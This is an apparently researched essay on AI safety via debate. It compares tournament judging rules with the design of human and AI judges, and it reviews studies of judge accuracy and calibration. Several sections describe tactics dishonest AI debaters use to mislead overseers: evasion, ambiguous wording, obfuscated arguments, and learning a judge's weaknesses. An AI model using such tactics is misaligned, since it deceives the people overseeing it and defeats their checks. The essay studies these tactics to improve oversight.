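Tournaments and AI debate also differ in how much of the case debaters present, and better judges would not change that. A policy debater has to set out the whole case in the constructive speeches. In the theory of AI debate, nobody does this, because the whole case may be far too large. It is a tree of claims, each resting on smaller ones, and the debaters follow a single branch down to something the judge can check.

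In the prime-counting example, if the range contains 10³⁰ numbers, the debaters need only about a hundred halvings to reach the one they disagree about. A written case that dealt with every number would be far too long to read. If debaters had to state everything at the start, the judge could settle only questions with a complete argument short enough to read and check. If the judge can also make random checks, these questions form the class MA, which computer scientists believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

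The ban on late arguments would also need rewriting. B cannot say in advance which step it will attack, because A hasn't stated the steps yet. Judges could instead accept a late argument only if it answers something the other side has just said, or if the debater had no earlier chance to make it.

AI researchers have other remedies that tournaments lack. They can let a debater give up a little of its reward in exchange for another round. If B invents a flaw in its last turn, A can use the extra round to show that the flaw isn't real, but A would be wasting its reward if the flaw were real. Researchers can also have both debaters write at the same time, so that neither sees the other's latest statement before writing its own, although both might still hold something back for the end.

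Special roles create their own problems. Developers often train a single model to play both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. Giving the two sides different speeches and duties makes the theory harder to work out and may reduce this benefit. Current models also tend to agree with each other too readily. Training them to debate aggressively might fix that, but the aggression could carry over into their other work.

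How far these objections apply depends on the system. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the stronger model wrote out a complete solution before the critic replied. Tournament rules suit that arrangement better than they suit a debate that repeatedly halves a range, a hundred times over. The former debaters who raise the objection are mostly thinking of future systems that are trained much more heavily.

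### Measuring the judges

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers human supervision of AI in general and takes many of its questions from Irving and Askell. It assumes that an AI system's work really is good or bad, that someone could in principle find out which, and that the system has more knowledge of the task than the people rating it. The problem is then to design a procedure that gets good training signals from fallible raters. Tournament customs have no special standing in this approach, so a chaired panel would have to do better than the alternative procedures.

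One alternative is to ask each rater for a confidence level and give confident answers more weight. Suppose three judges hear the debate about the shop's code separately. Two are 55% confident that the change works, and the third is 90% confident that it doesn't. A majority vote would approve the change. But suppose the change was as likely as not to work beforehand, the judges' confidence is accurate and their errors are independent. Then the odds that it works are

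(0.55 / 0.45) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.17,

or about six to one against, which is a probability of 14%. The manager should keep the change out of the live system.

If the third judge claims 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, the last factor becomes 0.40 / 0.60, and the odds come out almost exactly even. This is why AISI wants to consider giving less weight to a rater's less confident answers, and less weight to raters whose confidence has proved unreliable. Both adjustments depend on probability calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. Researchers can measure calibration only with questions whose answers they already know.

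AISI also wants to know how long raters should think. A universities panel has 15 minutes to decide, whether the debate was close or one-sided. AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly. More thought adds little to an easy decision and may never settle a hard one, so raters could spend the time on other debates. Auditors find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when almost everything in the sample is fine. Tournament judges get no practice at this, since every debate they hear has a result to decide.

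This approach allows judges to confer. AISI asks whether raters should discuss their preferences first and notes that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy. It also wants researchers to test cross-examination in debates between people. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a version of cross-examination in 2020, after finding that debaters could win by using ambiguous language. In their version, a questioner can ask a copy of the AI debater, saved earlier in the debate, what it meant by a word. The copy can't adjust its answer to suit what came later. Experiments with people can only approximate this method because human debaters can adjust their answers.

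### Where they disagree

AISI and Irving and Askell would both test judges on questions with known answers, which tournaments don't have. People who worry about drift doubt that a judge's good score would last once debaters start training against that judge. Askell hoped to do much of the testing before training began. Irving and Askell also saw the difficulty, and wanted experimenters to train the human debaters before measuring the judges, because a judge who catches every clumsy lie may never have faced a skillful one.

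Tournament organisers and AISI also have different reasons for wanting several judges. Organisers want every judge to apply the same standard, but the calculation above works only if the judges make different mistakes. If all three had learned from the same trainer to trust long explanations, multiplying their odds would count the same error three times. Training could still help if it removes more errors than it causes the judges to share, but organisers cannot tell whether it does from how often the judges agree.

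The views also differ on signs of honesty. Irving and Askell preferred to give judges written transcripts in their experiments, which would leave out tone of voice and hesitation, because a person may betray a lie in ways an AI never would. AISI asks whether people could use such signals to judge AI systems too, perhaps with tools that examine a model's internals. People who have watched debaters pick up a judge's favourite phrases would expect trained models to imitate whichever signals the judge can see.

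In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, Irving and Askell kept contact between the debaters and a lay judge to a minimum. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In a second informal debate, about quantum computers, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell acknowledge that two informal debates prove very little. Still, AI developers might not want to copy the tournament custom that judges normally stay silent until the speeches are over.

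Explaining a verdict has drawbacks as well as benefits. Supporters of tournament practice value oral adjudication because it forces the judge to give grounds that others can question, whereas a pooled probability gives the shop's manager only a number. But debaters also use adjudications to learn how to win next time. If developers feed a judge's explanations back into training, the debaters could learn the judge's weaknesses faster than they would from wins and losses alone.

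Drift is much less of a worry when nobody trains the debaters on the verdict. The manager deciding about one code change could use the chair, the panel and the explanation without teaching the AI systems anything about the people judging them. The systems may still know tricks they learned from other judges.

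## Judging who argued better and judging who is right

If a tournament were judged perfectly, the better team would still win after the two teams swapped sides. Nobody has the correct answer to a motion about free public transport, so tournament organisers want the result to depend on the debaters. In a perfectly judged AI debate, the debater with the true answer would win, so swapping sides would change the winner every time. The shop's manager wants to know whether customers will still be charged twice and doesn't care which AI system is the better debater.

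Tournament rules were written for judging who argued better. Some of them would also help a judge find the truth, but others would get in the way.

### The ordinary intelligent voter

WUDC's 2015 manual says that a team wins by being persuasive about what its side has to prove, within the rules. Judges must imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", so that persuasiveness doesn't depend on each judge's tastes. This person reads the news closely, has no opinion on the motion and no specialist knowledge, and can follow a complicated argument once someone explains it. WUDC concedes that few real people, if any, are like this. World Schools judges work to the same standard.

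The voter isn't gullible, so a judge may not reward nonsense on the grounds that an ordinary person would have fallen for it. Bare appeals to emotion or authority earn little, and delivery matters only if it helps get the reasons across. Speakers gain nothing by sounding clever or by making more arguments than anyone else. An AI judge that followed these rules might have resisted the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, which won by writing at length.

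The rule about knowledge is harder to transfer. Tournament judges may use facts that any regular newspaper reader would know, such as that Russia is a major oil producer, but not the details of Iraqi troop movements. If a speaker names an example without explaining it, judges should discount it even if they know it well. That would stop debater A from winning the shop's debate by using a technical term without explaining it. But the shop chose a judge who can program, and she should use that knowledge. If A relies on a database feature that she knows doesn't exist, the shop wants her to say so.

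The rule still has some merit because a judge may be wrong about what she thinks she knows, and the debaters can't correct a belief she never mentions, as happened in one of Irving and Askell's informal debates. For AI oversight, it would make more sense to have judges state their beliefs during the debate and let both sides respond.

### A false claim that nobody answers

WUDC tells judges not to invent arguments for a team, or to complete or rebut the arguments it makes. A claim that isn't wildly implausible earns at least some credit unless another team rebuts it. Arguments that everyone ignores remain "as true in the context of the debate as they were when presented". If nobody answers a seriously implausible claim, judges may give it very little weight but can't disregard it entirely.

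Suppose A says that the payment provider keeps reference numbers for a month, and B doesn't respond. In fact the provider deletes them after an hour. A month sounds plausible, so a tournament judge would credit the claim, even one who used to work for the provider. If the verdict depends on this claim, the shop will put a faulty change into its live system. If the debate is part of training, A will earn a reward for saying something false. AI oversight has to deal with lies that an ordinary person would believe, and the exception for implausible claims doesn't catch those.

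The judge can still learn something from B's silence. Suppose she initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that B is arguing to win, so it challenges 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. It then stays silent about 10% of false claims and 70% of true ones, so its silence should raise her confidence from 50% to 88%. But if B can spot only 40% of false claims, it will stay silent about the other 60%, and her confidence should rise only to 54%.

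The credit an unanswered claim deserves therefore depends on the opponent's ability, as the benefit of debate did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A missing reply is also weak evidence for a claim if A made more claims than B had room to answer, or if both debaters are copies of one model and share the same false belief. The judge would do better to check unanswered claims, starting with those that could change the verdict. WUDC lets judges estimate how well an argument would have withstood a reply when the other team had no chance to give one, but only as a last resort.

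The ban on completing arguments is more useful. WUDC has noticed that judges often praise a speaker for "getting at a good point" that the speaker never made. A judge who fills in missing steps will probably do it more often for the side she already favours, and a debater in training would learn to leave the hardest step to her. For training, a sensible compromise might be to let judges disprove unchallenged claims but still forbid them to complete arguments. The manager deciding a single case can use anything she notices, though.

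### Comparing teams and enforcing their roles

A four-team ranking may not show which side won. If opening government comes first, opening opposition second, closing opposition third and closing government last, each side has three points. That result is enough for the tournament's organisers, but an overseer would learn nothing from it about the motion. World Schools debates avoid this problem by having only two teams.

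Judges in both formats also assess each team's contribution as a whole. This is reasonable for a motion about transport policy, where a good plan may have some bad effects. It is less reasonable for the shop's code, where one faulty route is enough to charge customers twice. B might answer four of A's points badly and still be right about the phone app. This is why Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing one flaw.

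WUDC also expects speakers to carry out duties that depend on their position, which it calls role fulfilment. It lists seven duties, including taking at least one point of information, keeping to time and, for the last opposition speaker, adding no new arguments. WSDC lets judges consider role fulfilment but not make it their main criterion. Some of these duties would help an overseer. For example, when a speaker refuses every question, the judge has less reason to think that the speech would hold up under questioning.

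The duty to be consistent has both benefits and drawbacks. If a speaker contradicts herself, at least one of her claims is false, so judges are right to give her less credit. But WUDC rules also require teams on the same side to be consistent with each other. Suppose opening government claims that free buses ended congestion in some city, and closing government knows that they didn't. Closing government would get little or no credit for arguments that contradict opening government, so it has a reason to keep quiet. An AI debater trained under this rule could learn to stand by its own side's mistakes.

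### How often judges agree

The best figures on agreement come from the 2014 HWS Round Robin, an invitational tournament for 16 of the world's strongest teams. Monash Debaters published the results. About 16 highly regarded judges, 13 of whom had been chosen to judge knock-out rounds at a world championship, wrote down their initial decisions before discussing each debate. The organisers also recruited 40 staff and students with no experience of competitive speaking, gave them a half-hour introduction and seated them in panels of three. These novices heard the same 20 debates and decided separately.

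No expert panel began in complete agreement. For each pair of judges on a panel, the researchers counted the pairs of teams that the two judges had ordered differently, as in a calibration round. They then added the three counts to give the panel a score from 0 to 12. The first row below gives the average scores, and the other two rows are calculated from it.

| | Experts | Novices | Random rankings |
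|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement on a panel, from 0 to 12 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Pairs of teams that split the panel, out of six | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Comparisons on which any two judges agreed | 67% | 64% | 51% |

Ruth, Daniel and Mei, who disagreed about three of the six pairs before they talked, were therefore an average expert panel. The gap between experts and novices was not statistically significant, and it may overstate what experience contributes, because most of the experts probably knew the debaters by reputation and the novices didn't. But teams this strong may be harder to rank than ordinary ones.

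The panels' final rankings were closer. Expert and novice panels in the same room gave identical rankings, or differed on one pair of teams, in 44% of cases. They never differed on more than four pairs. Five debates had two novice panels, which differed from each other on an average of 0.8 pairs. Five debates are too few to prove much, though. No debate had two expert panels, so the study can't show how often a second expert panel would have reached the same result.

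Small differences added up over five rounds. If the novices had decided the results, the top team would have stayed first, but two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth.

### Position, region, gender and language

At the Round Robin, closing opposition tended to do better and opening government worse with both sets of judges. The effect was stronger among the novices, and Monash Debaters found a similar pattern in seven years of results from the event and at the 2014 world universities championship. The researchers concluded that the effect came from how the positions strike an audience rather than from the habits of experienced judges. Closing opposition may deserve some of its advantage, since it has heard more of the debate before it speaks. But speaking order doesn't affect which side is right, so an AI debate in which the last speaker tends to win needs correcting.

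Other studies have looked for similar effects in American school debates. Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, examined the Tournament of Champions from 2004 to 2009. To allow for differences in team quality, they assumed that if team A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. They found that region and side affected the results but the debaters' sex did not. They think these biases may explain why C so often beat A instead.

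Studies of other events have found a gender gap. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* analysed 89 tournaments from 2011 to 2016. Women were about 4 percentage points less likely than men to win a preliminary debate, and 2.5 to 3 points less likely once the analysis adjusted for differences between debaters and tournaments. *Speech & Debate* (2023), an article in the school newspaper The Talon, reports a larger gap from a study of 125,087 Public Forum debates, in which teams of two women were 17.1% less likely to win against teams of two men.

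A gap between men's and women's results doesn't prove that judges discriminate. Nguyen (2021), in *The (Great) Persuasion Divide*, compared 1,517 speeches from leading university tournaments and found that women hedged more and gave longer, vaguer answers to opponents' questions. In a *List of Propositions* (2021) from the same research, Nguyen notes that a gap could also come from the quality of the speeches, the topic or the speakers' reputations. Panels with more women were harsher towards female speakers, so mixing a panel won't necessarily remove a bias. In AI debate, judges who dislike hedging would teach an honest debater, which hedges when it is unsure, to sound certain.

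None of these studies measured the effect of a speaker's first language. WUDC's organisers clearly expect it to matter, because they hold separate knock-out rounds for teams whose speakers learned English as a second or foreign language. They also tell judges that a strong accent is not bad style and may count against a speaker only if the judges can't understand the words.

The statistics are improving slowly. The first two papers of this kind in the Monash Debating Review (2009) each used data from one tournament. More recently, according to UNLV, Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled twelve years of results from college Lincoln-Douglas debates to test whether one side has an advantage.

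### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two judges hear 100 debates on questions with known answers, and both always back the more fluent debater. If the more fluent debater is right in 60 of those debates, the judges will agree with each other every time but be right only 60% of the time.

If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, then in 100 debates they will, on average, both be right in 64 and both be wrong in four, so they will agree in only 68. Choosing judges for their consistency would therefore mean picking the less accurate pair.

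The experts at the Round Robin agreed on 67% of comparisons, almost exactly the rate the second pair would produce. Two judges who each follow fluency 80% of the time and go against it otherwise, independently of each other, would also agree 68 times in 100, but they would be right only 56 times. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish these two pairs.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges differ over which of two answers is right, one of them must be wrong. The experts differed on about a third of comparisons, so even if each debate had a correct ranking, they could not have averaged more than about 84% right. Agreement doesn't guarantee any useful minimum accuracy, because judges can all be wrong together.

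### Opinions that judges bring with them

Tournament judges don't always set their opinions aside. *The "Dirty Slate"* (2005), a thesis at Texas Tech University, found signs of political bias in the judging of parliamentary debates, in both tournament results and a survey. Without an answer key, though, it is hard to tell whether judges' opinions made their verdicts less accurate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, could measure whether judges were right because they used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half who were sceptical. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then either heard two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds or consulted a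 single copy, which argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The judges could ask questions in both conditions. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The final gap between debate and consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges, and the latter was not statistically significant. Most of the difference between the groups came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better.

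Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. About half of those judges changed their minds. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Having an opposing debater seems to have made judges less likely to be talked out of a right answer.

Debate was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. Judges who began with the wrong answer and low confidence corrected it in 61.5% of debates, but those who began with high confidence did so in only 33.3%. Judges also remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the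 judges' confidence after a debate was only slightly more useful than no opinion.

The experiment had no comparison group of judges told to set their opinions aside, so it doesn't show whether the tournament rule would have helped. The judges' first answers were right more than 60% of the time, so discarding them would have lost some information. A judge could instead write down an opinion before the debate, as these judges did, and then ask what the debaters had said to change it.

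Rahman and colleagues also ran the debates with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time with no assigned character, and 78.5% of the time when they gave it the background and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and let the debaters see them. This is some evidence against the idea that a judge should start with no opinions, though the assigned characters also included age, education and politics, and the gain may have come from those.

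## Whether judges can be trained and selected for accuracy

In a calibration round, judges learn to agree with the adjudication core. The shop's manager needs training that makes judges' verdicts right more often and makes judges less confident when a verdict is likely to be wrong.

Training for agreement can make a judge worse. Suppose the core is too impressed by technical explanations and would be right in 70 out of 100 debates on questions with known answers. A newcomer who would have been right in 75 learns to copy the core and falls to 70. The newcomer now agrees with the core more often, so the tournament would count the training as a success.

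Training for accuracy takes questions with known answers and a way of scoring judges that takes account of how sure they were.

### Scoring a judge's confidence

Counting right and wrong verdicts treats a judge who was 55% sure of a wrong answer the same as one who was 99% sure of it. The logarithmic score separates them. If p is the probability that the judge gave to the answer that turned out to be right, then

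score = log₂(p).

The best possible score is zero, and losses are measured in bits. A judge loses 0.15 bits by putting 90% on the right answer, 1 bit by putting 50% on each answer, 3.3 bits by putting 90% on the wrong answer (which leaves 10% for the right one), and 6.6 bits by putting 99% on the wrong answer.

Under this rule, judges do best by reporting what they really think. Take a judge who is right 70% of the time. If she says 70%, she loses 0.88 bits per debate on average. If she says 90%, she loses

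0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32 ≈ 1.10 bits,

which is worse than if she had admitted to knowing nothing. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper too, but it caps the loss on any one question, whereas the logarithmic loss keeps growing as a mistaken judge gets closer to certainty.

Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into bands by stated confidence, compare each band's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 70% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 80% are right. The gaps are 5 and 15 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15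 = 0.09. A single score wouldn't tell the judge what to change, but the separate gaps show that she is overconfident in the verdicts she feels surest about.

A judge who says 50% every time will have a calibration error of zero if each side is right half of the time, but those answers don't help anyone tell which side is right. Calibration error therefore means little without accuracy or a logarithmic score.

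### The New York University debate team

The experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* comes closest to testing tournament debaters on questions with known answers. Between February and August 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had 19 people at New York University take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The other was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

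The debates were about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The researchers chose hard questions, which most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Two debaters who had read the story argued before a judge who hadn't, one for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified.

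The judge gave probabilities at the start and after every round, questioned the debaters and decided when to stop. The judge's penalty was the logarithmic loss plus 0.05 bits for each extra round. In consultancies, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

These judges got far more feedback than tournament judges do. Before submitting a verdict, they saw what they would score if either answer was right. They learned the correct answer as soon as the debate ended, and filled in a form on why they had got it right or wrong. A leaderboard ranked them by average score, though their pay didn't depend on it. Later, the group met regularly to go over debates that had gone wrong.

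| | Sessions | Judge right | Average score (bits) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human debaters | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy, human consultant | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate, GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, even after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. With GPT-4, they detected no difference between debate and consultancy.

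The judges did worse on score than on accuracy. Only judges of human debates scored above −1, which is what they would have got by answering 50% and stopping immediately. Extra rounds lowered the scores somewhat, but poorly calibrated confidence lowered them more. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 80% of the time, and would have scored −0.72 if they had always given their chosen answer a probability of 80%.

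Judges were worst calibrated when they were nearly certain. When they were at least 95% confident about a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be too cautious. Debate seems to have improved their calibration, but part of each calibration error is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated judge will show gaps between confidence and accuracy when a confidence band contains only a couple of dozen verdicts. There were fewer consultancies than debates, so noise probably inflated the calibration error for consultancies more.

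Michael and colleagues' study can't show whether the judges' debating experience or the feedback they received contributed to the 84% accuracy. The researchers gave feedback to get the best out of their judges, and had neither a comparison group without feedback nor one without debating experience. They don't report whether accuracy rose over the seven months. Any trend would have been hard to interpret, because people joined and left, and the consultancies only began in June, when many participants already had months of practice with debates.

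The judges differed in accuracy. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. These differences seem to support selecting judges, though luck explains some of them. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, a judge who heard eight debates, about the average here, would have a perfect record a quarter of the time. For a judge who heard 18 debates, the chance would be 4%.

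Michael and colleagues also reviewed the human debates that judges got wrong, about 24 of them, and tagged the causes, with many debates having more than one. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. In 46%, the honest debater left good evidence unused, which the judge could have remedied only by asking for it. If closer attention had corrected every verdict in which the judge missed a clear argument, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%, close to the 92.5% ceiling the researchers estimated after allowing for doubtful questions.

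In a third of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the argument that decided it. Training might prevent this, but a rule requiring one more round, which Michael and colleagues suggested, would do so without any training.

### Judges picked without an answer key

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a larger experiment with similar questions and AI debaters (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). They hired 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 of them after a trial. They chose people who agreed with the other judges and explained their verdicts well, which is roughly how an adjudication core picks its chairs. They ignored how often each person had been right, to avoid tuning the experiment to the answers. After the initial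 training, the judges got no feedback.

In the main test, the judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. If anything, the debate judges were underconfident. For debates where the judge asked no questions, Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts given with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the test questions, and the judges had got 94% of those right. The shop's manager could use such a judge by approving changes only when the verdict is confident and testing the rest.

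Judges with no known debating background and no running feedback did slightly better than the debate team. The two results aren't directly comparable. Khan and colleagues fixed the debates at three rounds, which prevented judges from stopping early, and capped confidence at 95%, which ruled out the most heavily penalized mistakes. Still, anyone who thinks AI oversight needs tournament-trained judges has to explain why these judges did so well.

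The experiment can't show whether picking judges for agreement and good explanations helped, because Khan and colleagues don't report how accurate the nine rejected people would have been. It also can't show whether judges improved with practice. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across successive batches of debates, but the researchers kept changing the questions, prompts and AI models.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as a judge on 569 examples from the New York debates. It became more accurate when they trained it to give only the correct answer, but less accurate when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose about 6 points when it was shown four worked examples with their correct answers, and longer lists didn't raise it further. Both models learned more from correct answers than from an experienced judge's reasoning, but they are old models, and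 people may learn from explanations in a way that GPT-3.5 couldn't.

Both experiments date from when GPT-4 was among the strongest debaters available and often repeated quotations it had already used. In an October talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) reported that his group had since trained an AI judge to be well calibrated and found that its accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning. Google DeepMind had found no such benefit with weak AI judges on questions that involved no hidden text. Michael thought that debate would need about as much human feedback as companies were already using for ordinary training on human preferences.

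The human studies since then have addressed other questions. Rahman and colleagues studied judges' existing beliefs. Carro and colleagues had each of their 507 participants judge one debate, so that no debate could affect their judgment of another. This was a sensible precaution, but it gave judges no chance to improve. The judges' verdicts were more reliable when they were confident, which is encouraging for calibration. Whether judges become more accurate with continued feedback on debates still seems to be an open question.

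### What forecasters learned

Forecasting provides better evidence on training, because forecasters eventually learn the answers. It is also the field that gave Irving and Askell their hope of superjudges. American intelligence agencies sponsored a four-year series of tournaments in which forecasters gave probabilities for political and economic events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training course that took less than an hour. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those of an untrained control group. General cognitive ability also helped.

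Some forecasters studied probability, and others learned to work through scenarios, for instance by questioning their assumptions and checking that the chances of all outcomes added up to 100%. *Better forecasting* calls the result a rare exception, since the field has little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions.

The gain is modest, but the training takes only an hour. If the judges in the COVID-19 debates had improved by the same proportion, their Brier score would have fallen from 0.231 to between 0.206 and 0.217. Answering "50%" every time scores 0.25, so a short course would not have made them reliable overseers.

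Selection may help more. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives four reasons why the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd: it selected good forecasters, trained them, put them in teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, and used better formulas to combine their forecasts. The project moved its top performers into elite teams. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the best forecasters were more open-minded, better at inductive reasoning and more knowledgeable about geopolitics. They also worked in better teams, so their later success can't be credited to selection alone.

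These forecasters qualified through scored predictions, so selecting judges the same way first requires questions with known answers.

Some of what forecasters learned may not help a judge. A forecaster can look up anything and revise her forecast over weeks as news comes in, and nobody chooses events to mislead her. A judge sees mainly what two debaters decided to show, and one of them may be lying. Probability courses also teach people to start from how often similar things have happened, which doesn't help in an experiment where each answer is equally likely to be right. Scoring, feedback and the habit of changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence should still help judges.

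Frame-of-reference training, which employers use, looks much more like a calibration round. People who will rate staff watch recorded examples of work, rate them and compare their ratings with experts' ratings, until they share an idea of what good work looks like. Psychologists usually measure a rater's accuracy by how well the ratings match the experts', so even a large gain on that measure is no evidence that judges trained this way would pick the right answer more often in an AI debate.

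### Lies that careful judges missed

In 2019, OpenAI researchers tested whether judges could find the right answer in debates about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They began with paid online workers, who tended to rush. They then switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but these judges still didn't reliably find the right answer.

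Dishonest debaters evaded awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or changing the subject with questions of their own. Training could help by teaching judges to list unanswered questions, as some tournament judges do, and count them against the debater who evaded them. But the judges found it hard to keep track, so the researchers made each round deal with a single disputed claim.

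Dishonest debaters who spoke first could also gain an advantage by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then filling in the breakdown with statements that were each true. An experienced judge may notice this, but it is simpler to have both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, as the researchers did.

Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. He says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Asked about the first group, he lists 2, 3 and 5, and asked about the second, he lists 5 and 7. He has counted 5 twice by letting "between" include both ends each time. A judge who has learned to ask for definitions would catch the error.

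In the physics debates, though, a phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean several things, depending on whether it covered the air inside the ice and whether it referred to volume or weight. Honest debaters used such phrases too, because they had only a few lines to explain unfamiliar ideas. A judge who penalized all vague language would therefore often have penalized honest debaters. Cross-examining a saved copy of the debater avoids this problem, but it requires changing the protocol, and training the judge could not replace it.

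Barnes and Christiano later reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, a problem they did not know how to fix. Counting primes shows why better judging wouldn't solve it. Two debaters who disagree about how many primes are in a range can look for the mistake by repeatedly halving the range. This always works if each debater knows the exact count for every part, but it can fail if they can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones.

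The dishonest debater overstates the total by 1,024 and spreads the excess evenly across the range. Each time the debaters halve the range, the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, and either half contains only about half of the remaining errors. After ten halvings, roughly one error remains. If it takes twenty halvings to reach a range short enough to count, the chance of ending up on an error is about one in a thousand. The honest debater will almost certainly end up challenging a correct count, even though they are sure the total is wrong.

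At most, training can teach a judge to answer "50%" when neither debater can resolve an argument. This avoids a confident mistake but leaves the question unanswered, and when the debaters are being trained, it would give the dishonest one half the reward. Theorists have since proposed changes to the debate protocol itself, including prover–estimator debate (2025).

Michael and colleagues saw little of this problem in New York, where the debaters could quote the story. A judge could therefore do well in hundreds of practice debates about stories without facing the kind of argument most likely to mislead her.

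### A calibration round with answers

Organisers could keep much of the calibration round's format but record debates on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't, such as bugs in unfamiliar code or details of stories the judges haven't read. Equally skilled debaters would defend the right and wrong answers, and the right answer would come first in half of the debates. Some debates should contain a plausible claim that nobody challenges, and others should contain an obfuscated argument, so that judges learn to recognise both.

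The adjudication core should take the test before anyone else, since an ordinary calibration round never tests the core itself.

Each judge would still watch alone, but would write down a probability before the debate and after each round, along with the claims they had checked. The organisers would then reveal the answer and the scores, and the judges would discuss which question or check could have settled the matter. The New York judges developed similar advice in their group sessions, telling each other to ask a consultant for evidence against the other answer, to confront the consultant with the best rival account of the story, and not to believe a debater just because the debater engaged with their questions.

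Organisers couldn't rank the judges reliably from one round. A judge whose true accuracy is 84% could easily score anywhere from 73% to 95% on 40 debates. Some of the top scorers will have been lucky, so organisers should retest them on new debates before giving them important work. Testing whether the training works takes even more data. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 84% to 89%, researchers would need about 730 verdicts from trained judges and as many from a comparison group that judged the same debates without feedback. In practice they would need more, because judges who hear the same debate tend to make the same mistakes.

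Feedback can also teach judges to rely on cues other than the quality of the arguments. Michael and colleagues hid from judges how long each debater took to write, because dishonest debaters often took longer. Their judges still discovered that asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story sometimes made it reveal the answer it was arguing against. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

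Judges who learn the signs that a particular model is lying will keep scoring better until it is replaced with a model whose lies are harder to detect. The last test in any course should therefore use debaters the judges have not seen before.

### Questions that nobody can check

Judges can get feedback only on questions that somebody can answer, but AI oversight matters most where no one knows the answer. Michael and colleagues called this an open problem. They proposed giving skilled judges calibration training and continuous feedback on a wide range of hard questions, training an AI judge on their verdicts, and then checking the AI's verdicts against human judgments as it moved into new subjects. But if people judge less accurately in a new subject, those checks won't reveal the decline.

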